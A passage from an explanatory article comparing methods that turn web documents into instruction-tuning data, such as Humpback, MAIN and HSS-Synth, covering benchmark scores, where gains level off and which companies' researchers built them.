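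This is a strong result for about 230,000 pairs, but it provides little evidence about human-written responses, because Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, wrote both the instructions and the final answers. The new model may have picked up some of the official model's training through the larger model's outputs. Peng and colleagues conclude that the source documents are unsuitable as answers and work better for supplying facts. Magpie, a synthetic dataset that uses no web documents, averaged 54.59 on the same base model, so the advantage of starting from web text is about three points at most in this comparison.

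More data may also help less than it did for Humpback, whose results were still improving at 40,000 web pairs. With HSS-Synth, most knowledge scores levelled off at about 23,000 pairs, writing and other preference scores at about 46,000, and instruction following at about 76,000.

Large developers know about these methods. Researchers at Meta created Humpback, MAIN's lead author was an intern at Microsoft, and HSS-Synth's lead author did the work during internships with Alibaba's Qwen team and Ant Group. But their papers describe experimental models, and a company's researchers can publish a method that its products never use. The rewriting described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* was used for a released model, but it started from synthetic data rather than human-written web text.
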